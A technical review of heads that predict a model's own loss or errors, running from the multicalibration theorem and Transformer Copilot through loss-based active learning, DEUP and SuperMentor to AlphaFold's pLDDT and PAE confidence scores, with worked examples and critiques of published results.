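Gollakota and colleagues define a head's advantage as the mean squared error of the self-estimate minus that of the head, where both are predictions of the actual loss. In the example with two groups, the head moves each estimate by 0.12 to reach the correct average, so its advantage is 0.12² = 0.0144. For a family F of possible heads, they prove that

½ · (largest advantage in F) ≤ MCE(C, p) ≤ √(largest advantage in F′).

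Each test function in C is the difference between the output of a head in F and the self-estimate, multiplied by 1 − 2p. The slightly larger family F′ also contains blends of the self-estimate with heads in F.

The proof starts from the difference between the actual loss and the self-estimate, which for squared loss is (y − p)(1 − 2p). If a head's output differs from the self-estimate by δ(x), its advantage works out as

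2 E[δ(x)(1 − 2p)(y − p)] − E[δ(x)²].

The subtracted term is never negative, so the advantage can be positive only if the first term is positive. In that case, the test function δ(x)(1 − 2p) detects a multicalibration error. Conversely, if a test function of this form, with δ(x) between −1 and 1, detects an error of size β, then adding β · δ(x) to the self-estimate gives a head with an advantage of at least β².

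The bounds can be loose, so the theorem is better for determining whether an advantage exists than for estimating its size. If F contains only the head from the example, the bounds place the multicalibration error between 0.0072 and 0.12, and the actual value is 0.0144.

The kind of error that an advantage reveals depends on what the head receives.

| The head receives | An advantage reveals |
|---|---|
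| Only the base model's probability | Ordinary miscalibration, such as predictions of 0.8 that come true 60% of the time |
| The input as well | Miscalibration in groups that the head can pick out from the input |
| The base model's internal features as well | Miscalibration in groups that the head can pick out from those features |
| External features, such as another model's features or a doctor's notes | Miscalibration in groups that only the outside information may identify |

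The base model computes its internal features from the input, so a powerful enough head could recompute them. Access to these features therefore matters most for small heads. External features, however, can contain facts that no head could compute from the input.

For a classifier with a loss head, a second output that predicts its loss, the theorem implies that either the loss head adds little to the self-estimate or the main output's probabilities could be better. Gollakota and colleagues consider a small advantage the ideal result at the end of training, but the loss head may still help during training by exposing regions where the probabilities are wrong. They compare this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another tries to detect the fakes. The detector helps the generator improve, but ideally it can no longer find the fakes when training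 ends.

The same reasoning applies to a probe on frozen features. If the probe beats the self-estimate, the features contain information that the model's last layer did not use well. A developer could use that information to correct the model's probabilities, or keep the probe as a separate warning and leave the model unchanged.

### Experiments on credit and marketing data

Gollakota and colleagues looked for the predicted relationship in two public datasets, one on credit card defaults and one on a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six kinds of base model, from naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) to small neural networks, and four kinds of loss predictor, each of which received the input and the base model's probability. They measured multicalibration error as the worst value of a smoothed version of expected calibration error across 13 groups of customers in the credit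 data and 15 in the marketing data. The groups combined features such as occupation, education and gender.

The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the base model had higher multicalibration error, and this held for all four kinds of predictor. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, which were poorly calibrated overall, a neural-network loss predictor also had a larger advantage in the groups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, its advantage was negligible in every group.

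The theorem did not guarantee this pattern, because it concerns groups that the head picks out, whereas the researchers chose these groups in advance. The results suggest that training a loss predictor is a practical way to look for miscalibrated groups. They are weaker evidence about heads on deep networks, because none of the loss predictors received internal features.

### What the theorem leaves out

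The theorem assumes a proper loss, such as squared loss or cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. For any proper loss, the factor 1 − 2p becomes the loss when y is 1 minus the loss when y is 0. For cross-entropy, the self-estimate is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and the proof needs limits on how close they can come to 0 or 1 because the loss is otherwise unbounded. Gollakota and colleagues extend the result to other losses if no fixed substitution of outputs, such as replacing every "cat" with "dog", would lower the model's average loss. They work with two classes and say many of the results carry over to more.

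Both sides of the inequality are averages over one fixed distribution of inputs and outcomes. After a distribution shift, a multicalibrated model may no longer be multicalibrated, and a head trained on the old data may do worse than the self-estimate. The theorem does not determine how much of the head's earlier advantage remains.

The result also depends on the family of heads. If a linear head has no advantage, a deeper head might still have a large advantage. The theorem concerns exact averages, while a real head learns from a limited sample and can overfit, so a head that fails to beat the self-estimate may have been trained on too few labels.

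Some outputs come with no confidence estimate for a head to beat. An image segmentation model that returns an outline, for example, may attach no probability to it. Language models give probabilities to words, but Rabanser and Papernot point out that researchers have not agreed on how to turn the probability of a whole sequence into a confidence score. A long correct answer can have a low probability simply because there are many ways to word it.

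Heads with extra information are an important practical exception to the advice that a head should barely improve on a good model's own estimate. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere. The model might use the X-rays as well as possible, yet a head that also receives the patient's history could predict its errors better. The equivalence still holds, since the history could also improve the diagnosis, but the head's advantage is not evidence that the original model used its own inputs badly. The same is true when a head uses features from a separately trained model, as Jain and colleagues did in 2023 with CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions.

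A self-estimate also takes less work when users care about different losses, because each user can compute their own estimate from the same p. Gollakota and colleagues show that, given a suitable learning algorithm, developers can train one model whose self-estimates nearly match the best head in a family for every proper loss that does not change too sharply with p. Developers would then not need to train a separate head for each of these losses.

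### Ranking errors in selective classification

Rabanser and Papernot use the theorem to study how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ordering of its answers. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, a perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. They bound the shortfall by a sum of five terms:

- noise in the labels that no classifier could predict;
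- the limits of the classifier;
- ranking error;
- chance variation in a finite test set;
- imperfect training and distribution shift.

The ranking error at coverage c is the accuracy of the answers most likely to be right, minus the accuracy of the answers the system accepts, where both sets are the same size. A better head can reduce this term but cannot remove noise in the labels. For the four-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice exam questions, the average shortfall was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. The questions were sorted by how well people and language models agreed, so the comparison mixes noise with difficulty.

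They then state that if no head has an advantage above A, the ranking error is at most √(2A) at every coverage. This is false at low coverage. Suppose 1% of a classifier's answers are certain to be right, the rest are right 60% of the time, and the classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.604. Accepting 1% of the answers at random gives an accuracy of 60.4%, while accepting the best 1% would give 100%, so the ranking error is 0.396. The best possible head has an advantage of only about 0.0016, because it improves the estimate substantially for just 1% of answers, so the stated limit on the ranking error would be 0.056.

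The proof mistakenly drops a factor of 1/c. Restoring it raises the upper bound to 5.6, which is uninformative because a ranking error cannot exceed 1. The proof also assumes that one of the test functions compares the best answers with the accepted ones, which may not hold for a small family of heads.

A large advantage can come from overconfidence alone, though Rabanser and Papernot also treat it as proof of poor ranking. Suppose a classifier's answers are right 70% of the time at confidence 0.9 and 60% of the time at confidence 0.8. The ranking is correct, but the classifier estimates the chance of error as 0.1 and 0.2 when the real chances are 0.3 and 0.4. A head that adds 0.2 to each estimate has an advantage of 0.04 without changing the ranking.

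Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained image classifiers on 80% of the training images and used the rest to train a small network that predicted errors from the classifier's last 512 features. They repeated this after every pass through the data and recorded how the advantage changed from the first pass. On CIFAR-100, it grew a good deal for an ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling. It stayed almost level for an average of five separately trained classifiers and for self-adaptive training, a method that revises uncertain labels during training. On photographs of 196 types of car, it grew clearly for every method except the average of five classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it changed little for any method.

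If the advantage came only from general overconfidence, temperature scaling would remove much of it. The growth on CIFAR-100 therefore suggests that the features held information about individual images that the probabilities lacked. A level curve is harder to interpret because it shows only that the advantage stayed about where it was after the first pass, which may not have been zero.

### Transformer Copilot: predicting the error and correcting it

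If what a head learns about errors can improve the main output, a second model could learn the corrections directly. In *Transformer Copilot*, Zou, Ban and colleagues (2025) built such a system for language models. They call the main model the Pilot and the model that corrects it the Copilot.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In fine-tuning, the correct next token is known, so the correct probabilities are 1 for that token and 0 for the others. The Copilot learns to predict the correct probabilities minus the Pilot's. If the Pilot gives "cat" 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "fox" 0.1, and the correct token is "dog", the differences are −0.5, +0.6 and −0.1. Adding them to the Pilot's probabilities gives "dog" a probability of 1. A correctness head would only have flagged "cat" as doubtful, while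 these differences also identify "dog" as the replacement.

These differences are the residuals y − p from the theorem, one for each possible token. If the Pilot were perfectly calibrated within every group that the Copilot could pick out, the best prediction for each difference would be zero. Because the Copilot learns the residual instead of the loss, it can detect miscalibration even where p = 0.5.

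The system works as follows.

1. During fine-tuning, the Pilot processes an example and updates its weights as usual. The system stores the input, the Pilot's hidden states and its errors in a "Mistake Log" that keeps the latest 128 rounds.
2. The Copilot, a transformer that starts from the weights of a pretrained model in the same family, trains on samples from this log. It receives the input, the Pilot's hidden states averaged over its layers, and the errors on earlier tokens.
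3. In use, the correct tokens are unknown, so the Copilot receives its own earlier predictions in place of the real errors. The system adds its output, multiplied by a constant λ, to the Pilot's probabilities before choosing each token.

In one arithmetic problem, a person has one ticket and needs ten for three rides. The Pilot alone gave ten as the number left to buy, and the Copilot's correction changed the answer to nine.

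Zou and colleagues prove that a small enough positive λ reduces the expected squared error of a token's probability, provided the Copilot's systematic error is smaller than the Pilot's typical error. The theorem does not guarantee better answers or that one λ suits every token. They tested four values of λ from 0.3 to 1 on two benchmarks, and 1 usually worked best.

The table gives average accuracy, as a percentage, on six commonsense benchmarks and four arithmetic ones. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

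| Pilot | Copilot | Commonsense, Pilot alone | Commonsense, with Copilot | Arithmetic, Pilot alone | Arithmetic, with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small (0.08) | 0.04 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 3 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 59.7 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 1 | 82.1 | 84.0 | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 3 | 83.4 | 88.2 | 78.1 | 81.7 |

The largest relative gain, 34.5%, is in the top row, where the Pilot was very weak and the score rose from 11.3 to 15.2. The larger models gained about two to seven points. Extra size alone does not seem to explain these gains, since the Qwen pair, with 10 billion parameters in total, beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 87.4 and 80.8. A closer control would be an ordinary second model of the Copilot's size, fine-tuned on the same data and averaged with the Pilot. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of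 the gain comes from learning the Pilot's errors and how much from having a second model.

Zou and colleagues tested the Mistake Log by training a one-billion-parameter Copilot using only the latest version of the Pilot, without its earlier mistakes. With the three-billion-parameter Llama as the Pilot, arithmetic accuracy was 61.1, compared with 63.2 for the full method and 59.7 for the Pilot alone. In this test, more than half the gain depended on the record of earlier errors.

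Zou and colleagues also attached a trained Copilot to new Pilots of the same design that had been fine-tuned separately. Performance changed by only about 0.2%, so the Copilot had not learned quirks of one training run. But the new Pilots probably started from the same pretrained weights, so the test does not show that a Copilot could correct an unrelated model. They also warn that a Mistake Log from narrow fine-tuning data may miss kinds of error that matter elsewhere.

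## Loss-prediction heads on images and tables they were not trained on

A head that predicts a base model's loss can pick out unlabelled examples that the model will probably get wrong. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, used such a head to reduce labelling work. In active learning, people label a small random set of examples, train a model on it, and then use the model to help choose which examples to label next. Reducing this work matters most where labels are expensive, as with medical scans that only a specialist can read.

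### Choosing which images to label

Yoo and Kweon start with 1,000 labelled images and train the base model and the head on them together. The head then predicts the loss on unlabelled images, people label the 1,000 with the highest predicted loss, and training continues on the larger set. On CIFAR-10, the head scores only a random 10,000 of the unlabelled images in each round, because the top 1,000 from a larger pool tend to resemble one another.

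The head takes the output of each of the CIFAR-10 classifier's four blocks of layers, averages it over all positions in the image and turns the averages into 128 numbers. A final layer combines the four sets of numbers into one predicted loss. Yoo and Kweon tried deeper and wider heads, which made little difference.

Squared error, the obvious way to train the head, worked badly. The base model's losses shrink as it learns, so a typical loss might be 2 early on and 0.1 later. A head trained on squared error mostly follows this general decline and learns less about which images are harder than others. Yoo and Kweon therefore divided each training batch into pairs and trained the head to put each pair in the right order. If image i has the larger true loss, the penalty is

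max(0, ξ − (l̂_i − l̂_j)),

where l̂_i and l̂_j are the predicted losses and the margin ξ is 1. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.4 are in the right order but only 0.5 apart, so the penalty is 0.5. It disappears once the gap reaches 1. Dividing all the true losses by 20 would not change the penalty, because their order would stay the same. The drawback is that the head's output is no longer an estimate of the loss and can only rank images.

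The table compares the base models after the last round of labelling, in percentages. Core-set selection chooses images whose features cover the unlabelled pool as evenly as possible.

| Task and measure | Random choice | Core-set | Entropy | Loss head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 87.64 | 90.10 | 90.59 | 91.01 |
| Object detection, mean average precision | 71.17 | 71.71 | 72.22 | 73.38 |
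| Human pose, body points located correctly | 78.62 | 79.85 | 78.99 | 80.46 |

On CIFAR-10, the head beat the base model's self-estimate, entropy, by only 0.42 points. Its lead was 1.16 points in object detection, where entropy reflects doubt about what an object is but not where its edges are, and 1.47 points in pose estimation, where the base model does not produce class probabilities.

The head was less accurate on these harder tasks. It ranked about 91% of pairs of test images correctly by loss on CIFAR-10, about 75% for poses and about 70% for object detection. Guessing would give 50% on each. For poses, its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the real losses, compared with 0.45 for entropy.

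### Separating noise from missing knowledge

A high loss does not always mean that a label would help. If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify, the model's loss on similar photographs will stay high however many of them people label. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, therefore subtract the part of the loss that no model could avoid:

u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

Here e(x) is the predicted loss on input x, and a(x) is the estimated loss of the best possible predictor. The difference, u(x) = e(x) − a(x), estimates how much of the loss more data or a better model could remove. Researchers usually call a(x) aleatoric uncertainty and u(x) epistemic uncertainty.

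Suppose a model predicts the yield of chemical reactions. For reaction A it predicts 10 grams, but the real yield averages 7 grams and varies between runs with a variance of 4. The expected squared loss is (10 − 7)² + 4 = 13, and a better prediction could remove 9 of that. For reaction B, the model predicts the average yield exactly, but the variance is 13, so the expected loss is also 13 and no better prediction could reduce it. A head that predicts only the loss would give both reactions the same priority for measurement, although new data would improve only the prediction for A.

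Many other methods estimate missing knowledge from disagreement between several trained models. If all the models predicted 10 grams for reaction A, they would agree even if they were all wrong by 3 grams. A predictor trained on actual errors can detect a mistake that the models share.

Lahlou and colleagues train their error predictor, e(x), on held-out errors, and they criticise Yoo and Kweon's head for learning only from training examples. Active learning provides held-out errors without extra labelling, because the loss on each newly labelled example can be recorded before the model trains on it. Training on the example usually lowers that loss, so old records soon become outdated. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra inputs, such as how densely the training data cover the region around x.

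Repeated measurements can supply a(x). If three runs of reaction A yield 5, 7 and 9 grams, the squared distances from the mean are 4, 0 and 4. Dividing their sum by 2, one less than the number of runs, gives an estimated variance of 4.

Any error in a(x) produces an equal and opposite error in u(x). If the noise estimate for reaction A were 1 instead of 4, the removable loss would appear to be 12 instead of 9. If the noise estimate were 15, the removable loss would appear to be −2, which is impossible, and the model's 3-gram mistake would go unnoticed.

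When no noise estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero. If e(x) is accurate, the result is an upper bound on the removable loss, and it still ranks examples correctly when they are all about equally noisy. When noise varies, using it to choose examples can mean labeling the noisiest ones repeatedly. Reactions A and B, for example, would both score 13.

The main image and drug experiments set a(x) to zero because no estimate was available, and the function-optimisation experiments did so because the data had no noise. These experiments therefore test how well DEUP predicts total error, but not how well subtracting a(x) works.

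For the image test, Lahlou and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. The classifier gives each class a separate yes-or-no probability, so the correct output for a house number is "no" to all ten. To give the loss predictor similar errors to train on, they trained temporary classifiers without some of the CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the losses on those classes. DEUP's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual losses on house numbers, compared with 0.381 for an ensemble of separately trained networks and 0.287 for Monte Carlo dropout. DEUP and the ensemble each distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.933.

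### One head for many image datasets

DEUP users have to train an error predictor for each new task. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) instead trained loss heads on a very large image collection and released them with their base models, so that others could use them on new datasets without further training.

They first had to solve a problem with joint training. Training either output changes the layers they share, and changes that help one can harm the other. When they trained a vision transformer and a loss head together, this conflict made both worse. The existing method limited the damage by stopping training early, after about 12 passes through the data. The problem is common. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) reports that 15 of 22 approaches had to trade the quality of the features against that of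 the uncertainty estimates.

Kirchhof and colleagues fixed this by keeping the head's loss from changing the shared features throughout training, which makes the head a probe. Yoo and Kweon had done the same for only the last 80 of their 200 passes on CIFAR-10. Kirchhof and colleagues could therefore compute the base model's features once, store them and train the head on the stored copies. Training a head for a large vision transformer took less than two and a half hours on one graphics processor instead of 18 days. They also adopted Yoo and Kweon's pairwise loss, so that the head would still suit users who later switched to a loss on a different scale.

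The final heads were trained on ImageNet-21k, which has 14.2 million images in about 21,800 classes. The test datasets contain classes that may not be among the base model's labels, so the tests instead use the definition of a right answer from URL, a benchmark that Kirchhof and three colleagues published in 2023. For each image, URL finds the other image in the same dataset with the most similar features. The match counts as right if both images belong to the same class, for example the same breed of cat. The score, R-AUROC, is the chance that an image with a wrong match gets a higher predicted loss than an image with a right match.

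URL tested eleven methods on images of birds, cars and online products. Across all models, R-AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a separate measure of how well the uncertainty estimates matched disagreements between human labellers, which suggests R-AUROC measures something real about the images. On the same three datasets, protecting the shared features raised the share of correct matches by 6.5 percentage points and R-AUROC by 0.021, though the R-AUROC gain was within the variation between runs. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k raised R-AUROC by another 0.028.

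Kirchhof and colleagues then tested the head on twelve datasets it had not been trained on. The table shows some of the results, with the entropy of the base model's ImageNet-21k class probabilities for comparison.

| Dataset | R-AUROC, loss head | R-AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (used for training) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech 101 (everyday objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 0.740 | 0.724 |
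| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CUB 200 (bird species) | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Cars 196 (car models) | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| House numbers | 0.495 | 0.524 |
| Average of all twelve unseen datasets | 0.652 | 0.648 |

The head did better than guessing on eleven of the twelve datasets. It came close to its training result on general photographs, but it was much weaker on fine distinctions between birds or cars and useless on house numbers.

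Entropy did about as well overall, so the head had learned little beyond what was already in the base model's own probabilities. The theorem on beating the self-estimate predicts this for a base model with good probabilities, at least on the training data. The head's main benefit is convenience, because computing the entropy requires an output layer with 17 million weights that someone who only needs the features would not otherwise use.

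Predicted losses can be useful even when they rank images only modestly well. In an image search on Oxford Pets, 22.8% of the closest matches were of the wrong breed. Refusing the 10% of queries with the highest predicted loss in each class reduced this to 19.6%, and removing the same share of images from the search database reduced it to 16.3%.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

Kirchhof and colleagues concluded that the head had learned to recognise ambiguity in the image, which is the noise term in DEUP, and not gaps in the base model's knowledge. They give three kinds of evidence:

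- Images to which human labellers gave several labels, or none, tended to get higher scores than images with one clear label. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.701.
- Scores rose when the researchers blurred images, covered parts with grey boxes, zoomed in or added noise, and they rose further as the damage got worse.
- Scores on unseen datasets had almost the same distribution as scores on the training data. They could tell the two sources apart with an AUROC of only 0.503.

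The human labels are good evidence that the head detects ambiguity. The damaged images are less clear, because blurring both removes information and makes an image unlike most of the training data. The last test shows that the head does not give unfamiliar datasets higher scores in general. This is also a limitation, because a base model can make many more mistakes on a new dataset while the head's scores stay the same.

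The training data probably explain much of this. The head was trained on ImageNet-21k images that the base model had already trained on, so many of the remaining losses probably came from ambiguous pictures or bad labels, as with ConfidNet. The head also wasn't trained on any examples from outside the base model's training classes, whereas DEUP left some classes out of the base model's training so that its error predictor could train on such examples.

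Kirchhof suggests using the scores in active learning to avoid images that are too ambiguous to be worth labelling. The scores could then serve as a(x) in DEUP's formula. But the pairwise loss gives them no fixed scale, so a user would have to convert them into units of loss before subtracting them from e(x).

### Training on manufactured errors

Researchers can also create errors for a head to learn from. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) trained a separate network, the mentor, to predict the errors of an image classifier, the mentee. The mentor receives the image but not the classifier's internal features. One output imitates the classifier's class probabilities, and the other predicts whether the classifier's answer is right. Training focuses mainly on imitation at first and gradually shifts to predicting errors.

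Han and Zhang compared mentors trained on three sources of errors:

- ordinary test images;
- images with mild noise, blur, spatter or colour changes;
- adversarial images, which contain tiny changes calculated to make the classifier fail.

They used 70% of the original images for training and the rest for testing, and tested every mentor on all three kinds of image. Their measure averages a mentor's accuracy on the classifier's right answers and on its wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%.

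Mentors trained on adversarial images did best on all three image collections. Small changes to the images worked much better than large ones. On CIFAR-10, a mentor trained on the smallest changes scored 74.3%, while one trained on changes eight times as large scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing. Han and Zhang attribute this to slightly altered images lying close to the boundary between two of the classifier's classes, from which the mentor can learn where that boundary is.

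The number of errors may also matter. The convolutional classifier got 96.98% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, leaving only about 210 mistakes in the mentor's 70% share. ConfidNet had the same shortage of errors. Weak attacks create many more mistakes and still leave plenty of right answers, but strong attacks may leave too few right answers to learn from. Han and Zhang used equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch, which repeats the rarer kind without adding new examples. Adding the other two sources to the adversarial images improved the results only slightly.

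The mentor's architecture also mattered. With a convolutional classifier and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a vision-transformer mentor scored 73.1% and a convolutional mentor 61.9%. Han and Zhang combined the best choices in SuperMentor, a vision transformer trained on the adversarial images with the smallest changes. On ImageNet it scored 70.4%, compared with 66.7% for the best existing method, 65.1% for maximum class probability and 59.3% for ConfidNet.

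Adversarial images also made up a large part of the test, which favours a separate network. The attacks were designed against the classifier and can distort its probabilities, but may hardly affect a mentor with different weights. On one type of attack, SuperMentor scored 73.1% and the best existing method 64.7%. The test images came from the same collection and classes as the training images, so the results show transfer between kinds of image damage but not to new subjects.

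### From simulated tables to real ones

Researchers can make as many labelled examples as they like by simulating data. In *FoMo-X*, Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads trained on simulated tables work on real data. They attached small heads to a frozen model, FoMo-0D, which finds outliers in tables, such as a fraudulent payment among ordinary ones. FoMo-0D was also trained on simulated tables, and it can score the rows of a new table after reading a sample of normal rows, without further training.

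One head predicts the detector's AUROC on a whole table, a measure of how well the detector separates outliers from normal rows. A user could use this prediction to decide whether to trust the detector on a table with no labels. On new simulated tables, the predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the actual AUROC. On the real tables in ADBench, a collection of 47 outlier-detection datasets, the correlation was −0.01, so the predictions were useless there.

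Klüttermann and colleagues suggest that the head relied on regularities of the simulator that real tables lack, but they did not identify which ones. The simulator draws normal rows from one to five bell-shaped clusters, uses 5 to 100 columns, and makes outliers from rows that are improbable under those clusters. In such tables, the detector's success may depend largely on a few settings, such as the number of columns or how far the clusters overlap. A head could learn to recognise those settings without learning anything about what makes real outliers hard to find. Training new heads while holding one setting fixed at a time would help test this.

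A head that predicts the best cut-off score for calling a row an outlier also did worse on real data. The rank correlation between its predictions and the best cut-offs fell from about 0.95 to 0.60, and most of its predictions were too low.

Another head, which predicts how much the detector's output varies under Monte Carlo dropout, kept nearly all its accuracy on real tables. Its rank correlation was close to 0.99 on simulated tables and above 0.90 on most real ones. This variation depends only on the detector and the table, so computing it doesn't require knowing which rows are outliers. The detector's AUROC also depends on which rows are outliers, and the simulator's rule for creating them may not hold for fraud or disease. The dropout head's success is therefore weak evidence that a correctness head would transfer.

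A fourth head sorts rows into "surely normal", "likely normal", "likely outlier" and "surely outlier", and its results on real data were mixed. On one set of medical records, 0.58% of the "surely normal" rows were outliers, compared with 15.15% of the "likely normal" rows. The head labelled only seven rows "surely outlier", and one of those was normal. Across the real tables, the categories were most reliable where the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.9, so they were less useful where the detector was weaker and users most needed a warning.

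## AlphaFold and Segment Anything: heads for outputs without a probability

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, outputs a position in space for each atom. Meta's Segment Anything (SAM) outlines objects in photographs by outputting a mask, the set of pixels that belong to an object. Neither output comes with a probability of being right, so the theorem on beating the self-estimate does not apply.

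Being exactly right is also the wrong test for these outputs, so both systems have heads that predict how closely the output matches a known answer. A predicted atom is never in exactly the right place. If each of a mask's 10,000 pixels had an independent 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be less than 1 in 10^43, even though about 99% of the mask would be correct.

### AlphaFold 2's score for each residue

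AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, which biochemists call residues once they are joined in a chain, along with similar sequences from related proteins. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained a small head to predict how accurately the model places each residue. The measure of accuracy is an existing one, the local distance difference test (lDDT). *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes the calculation, which requires an experimental structure:

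1. Take the residue's central carbon atom and find the central carbons of all other residues within 15 Å of it in the experimental structure. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.
2. Measure the distances to these neighbours in both the experimental and the predicted structure.
3. Find the share of distances that agree to within 0.5 Å, then repeat with limits of 1, 2 and 4 Å.
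4. Average the four shares and multiply by 100.

Suppose a residue has four neighbours, and the predicted distances to them are wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å. The shares of distances within the four limits are 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 3/4. Their average is 0.56, so the lDDT is 56.

The head's prediction of this number is called pLDDT. For each residue, the head takes a list of 384 numbers from the end of the network and passes it through two hidden layers. *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, a walk-through of the code, explains that the output is a set of probabilities for 50 bins, each two points wide. The published score is their average:

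pLDDT = Σ p_k · v_k, with bin centres v_k = 1, 3, 5, …, 99.

If the head puts all its probability for a residue on the bin centred on 71, the residue's pLDDT is 71. The pLDDT is also 71 if the head puts half the probability on the bin centred on 91 and half on the one centred on 51. In the second case, the residue may be placed very well or rather badly, but the published score doesn't show this.

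The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability given to the correct bin, averaged over the residues. AlphaFold 2's default settings, which DP Technology (2021) included unaltered in the code for its own version of the model, give this loss a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the main loss on the predicted structure. The head therefore trains jointly with the rest of the network but probably has little effect on the shared features.

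The training structures come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures, and date from 30 April 2018 or earlier. The head trains only on structures with a resolution between 0.1 and 3 Å. Resolution is the size of the finest detail an experiment can distinguish, so a larger number means a blurrier structure and less reliable labels. The final network also trained on an earlier version's predictions for about 356,000 sequences, which made up three quarters of its examples. These predictions have no experimental resolution, so the limit probably excludes them from the head's training. If they were included, the head would partly learn to predict agreement with an older model.

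ConfidNet had too few errors to learn from, but this is less of a problem for AlphaFold's head, which predicts a graded score for every residue. Each training example is a stretch of up to 256 residues, or 384 later in training, and even a good prediction can contain badly placed residues. But the labels come from structures the network was trained to predict, so the head could still be overconfident on new proteins.

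AlphaFold 2 also outputs probabilities for the distance between each pair of residues, which could be used to estimate the accuracy of its predicted structure. Adding up the probability close to each distance in that structure would give a rough expected lDDT. Comparing this with pLDDT would show how much the confidence head adds to the distance probabilities.

### Predicted aligned error

A predicted structure can have a high pLDDT throughout and still have the wrong overall shape. Many proteins contain several domains, sections that fold independently, and AlphaFold may predict each domain correctly but misplace them relative to each other. This hardly changes a residue's lDDT, because most of its neighbours within 15 Å are in its own domain. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* explains that lDDT has this property by design, so that a well-predicted region scores well even when the whole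 structure cannot be aligned with the true one.

A second head predicts the errors that pLDDT misses. DeepMind (2021) defines the predicted aligned error (PAE) as the expected error in one residue's position when the predicted and true structures are aligned on another residue. Suppose a protein has two domains of 100 residues joined by a flexible linker, and AlphaFold predicts both domains well but cannot determine the angle between them. The table shows what the PAE might look like.

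| Position error in | Structures aligned on domain A | Structures aligned on domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 1 Å | 20 Å |
| Domain B | 20 Å | 1 Å |

A biologist could rely on the shape of either domain but not on a gap or contact between them. The full output for this protein has 40,000 values, one for every pair of residues.

The PAE head applies a single linear layer to the network's features for each pair of residues. It has 64 bins, each half an ångström wide except the last, which covers all errors above 31 Å. Jumper and colleagues added the head by fine-tuning the models after CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict structures that are not yet public. They use its output to compute pTM, an estimate of the TM-score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well two whole structures match.

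### Training the heads in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. It uses diffusion, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise over many steps. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) could not train the confidence heads as in AlphaFold 2, because diffusion training covers only one step at a time and so never produces a finished structure to compare with the real one.

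AlphaFold 3 therefore adds a "mini-rollout" to training, in which the model generates a complete structure using fewer, larger steps than normal. The training program matches identical chains and molecules in the prediction with those in the experimental structure, since swapping two identical chains is not an error. It then measures the prediction's accuracy and trains the heads to predict that measurement. The errors in these structures may differ somewhat from those in normal use, when the model takes smaller steps.

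AlphaFold 3 gives a pLDDT for each atom and keeps the PAE. It also predicts the error in the distance between two points, which can be measured without aligning the predicted and true structures.

### Calibration on newer structures

Jumper and colleagues tested the scores on PDB structures released after the training cutoff. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) also checked them on single residues and long proteins. A chain here is one protein molecule in an experimental structure.

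| Prediction | Test data | Correlation with the true score | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| pLDDT, whole chains | 10,795 chains | 0.76 | lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17 |
| pLDDT, single residues | 2,756,569 residues in 10,215 chains | 0.73 | lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9 |
| pTM | 10,795 chains | 0.85 | TM-score = 0.98 × pTM + 0.07 |
| pTM, long chains | 151 chains | 0.84 | not given |

Calibration was very good on average. The second fit gives an average lDDT of about 89 for residues with a pLDDT of 90, and about 70 for those with a pLDDT of 70. The head was not noticeably overconfident on newer structures, even though it learned from the network's own training examples. Individual residues varied much more around these averages. The correlation was 0.73, so pLDDT explained only about half of the variation in accuracy.

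These structures were new, but many of the proteins were similar to those in the training data, because Jumper and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within the test set. When they excluded close relatives of the training proteins for a separate test of accuracy, only 3,144 chains remained. The calibration results are therefore mainly evidence about new examples from the same source, not about unusual proteins.

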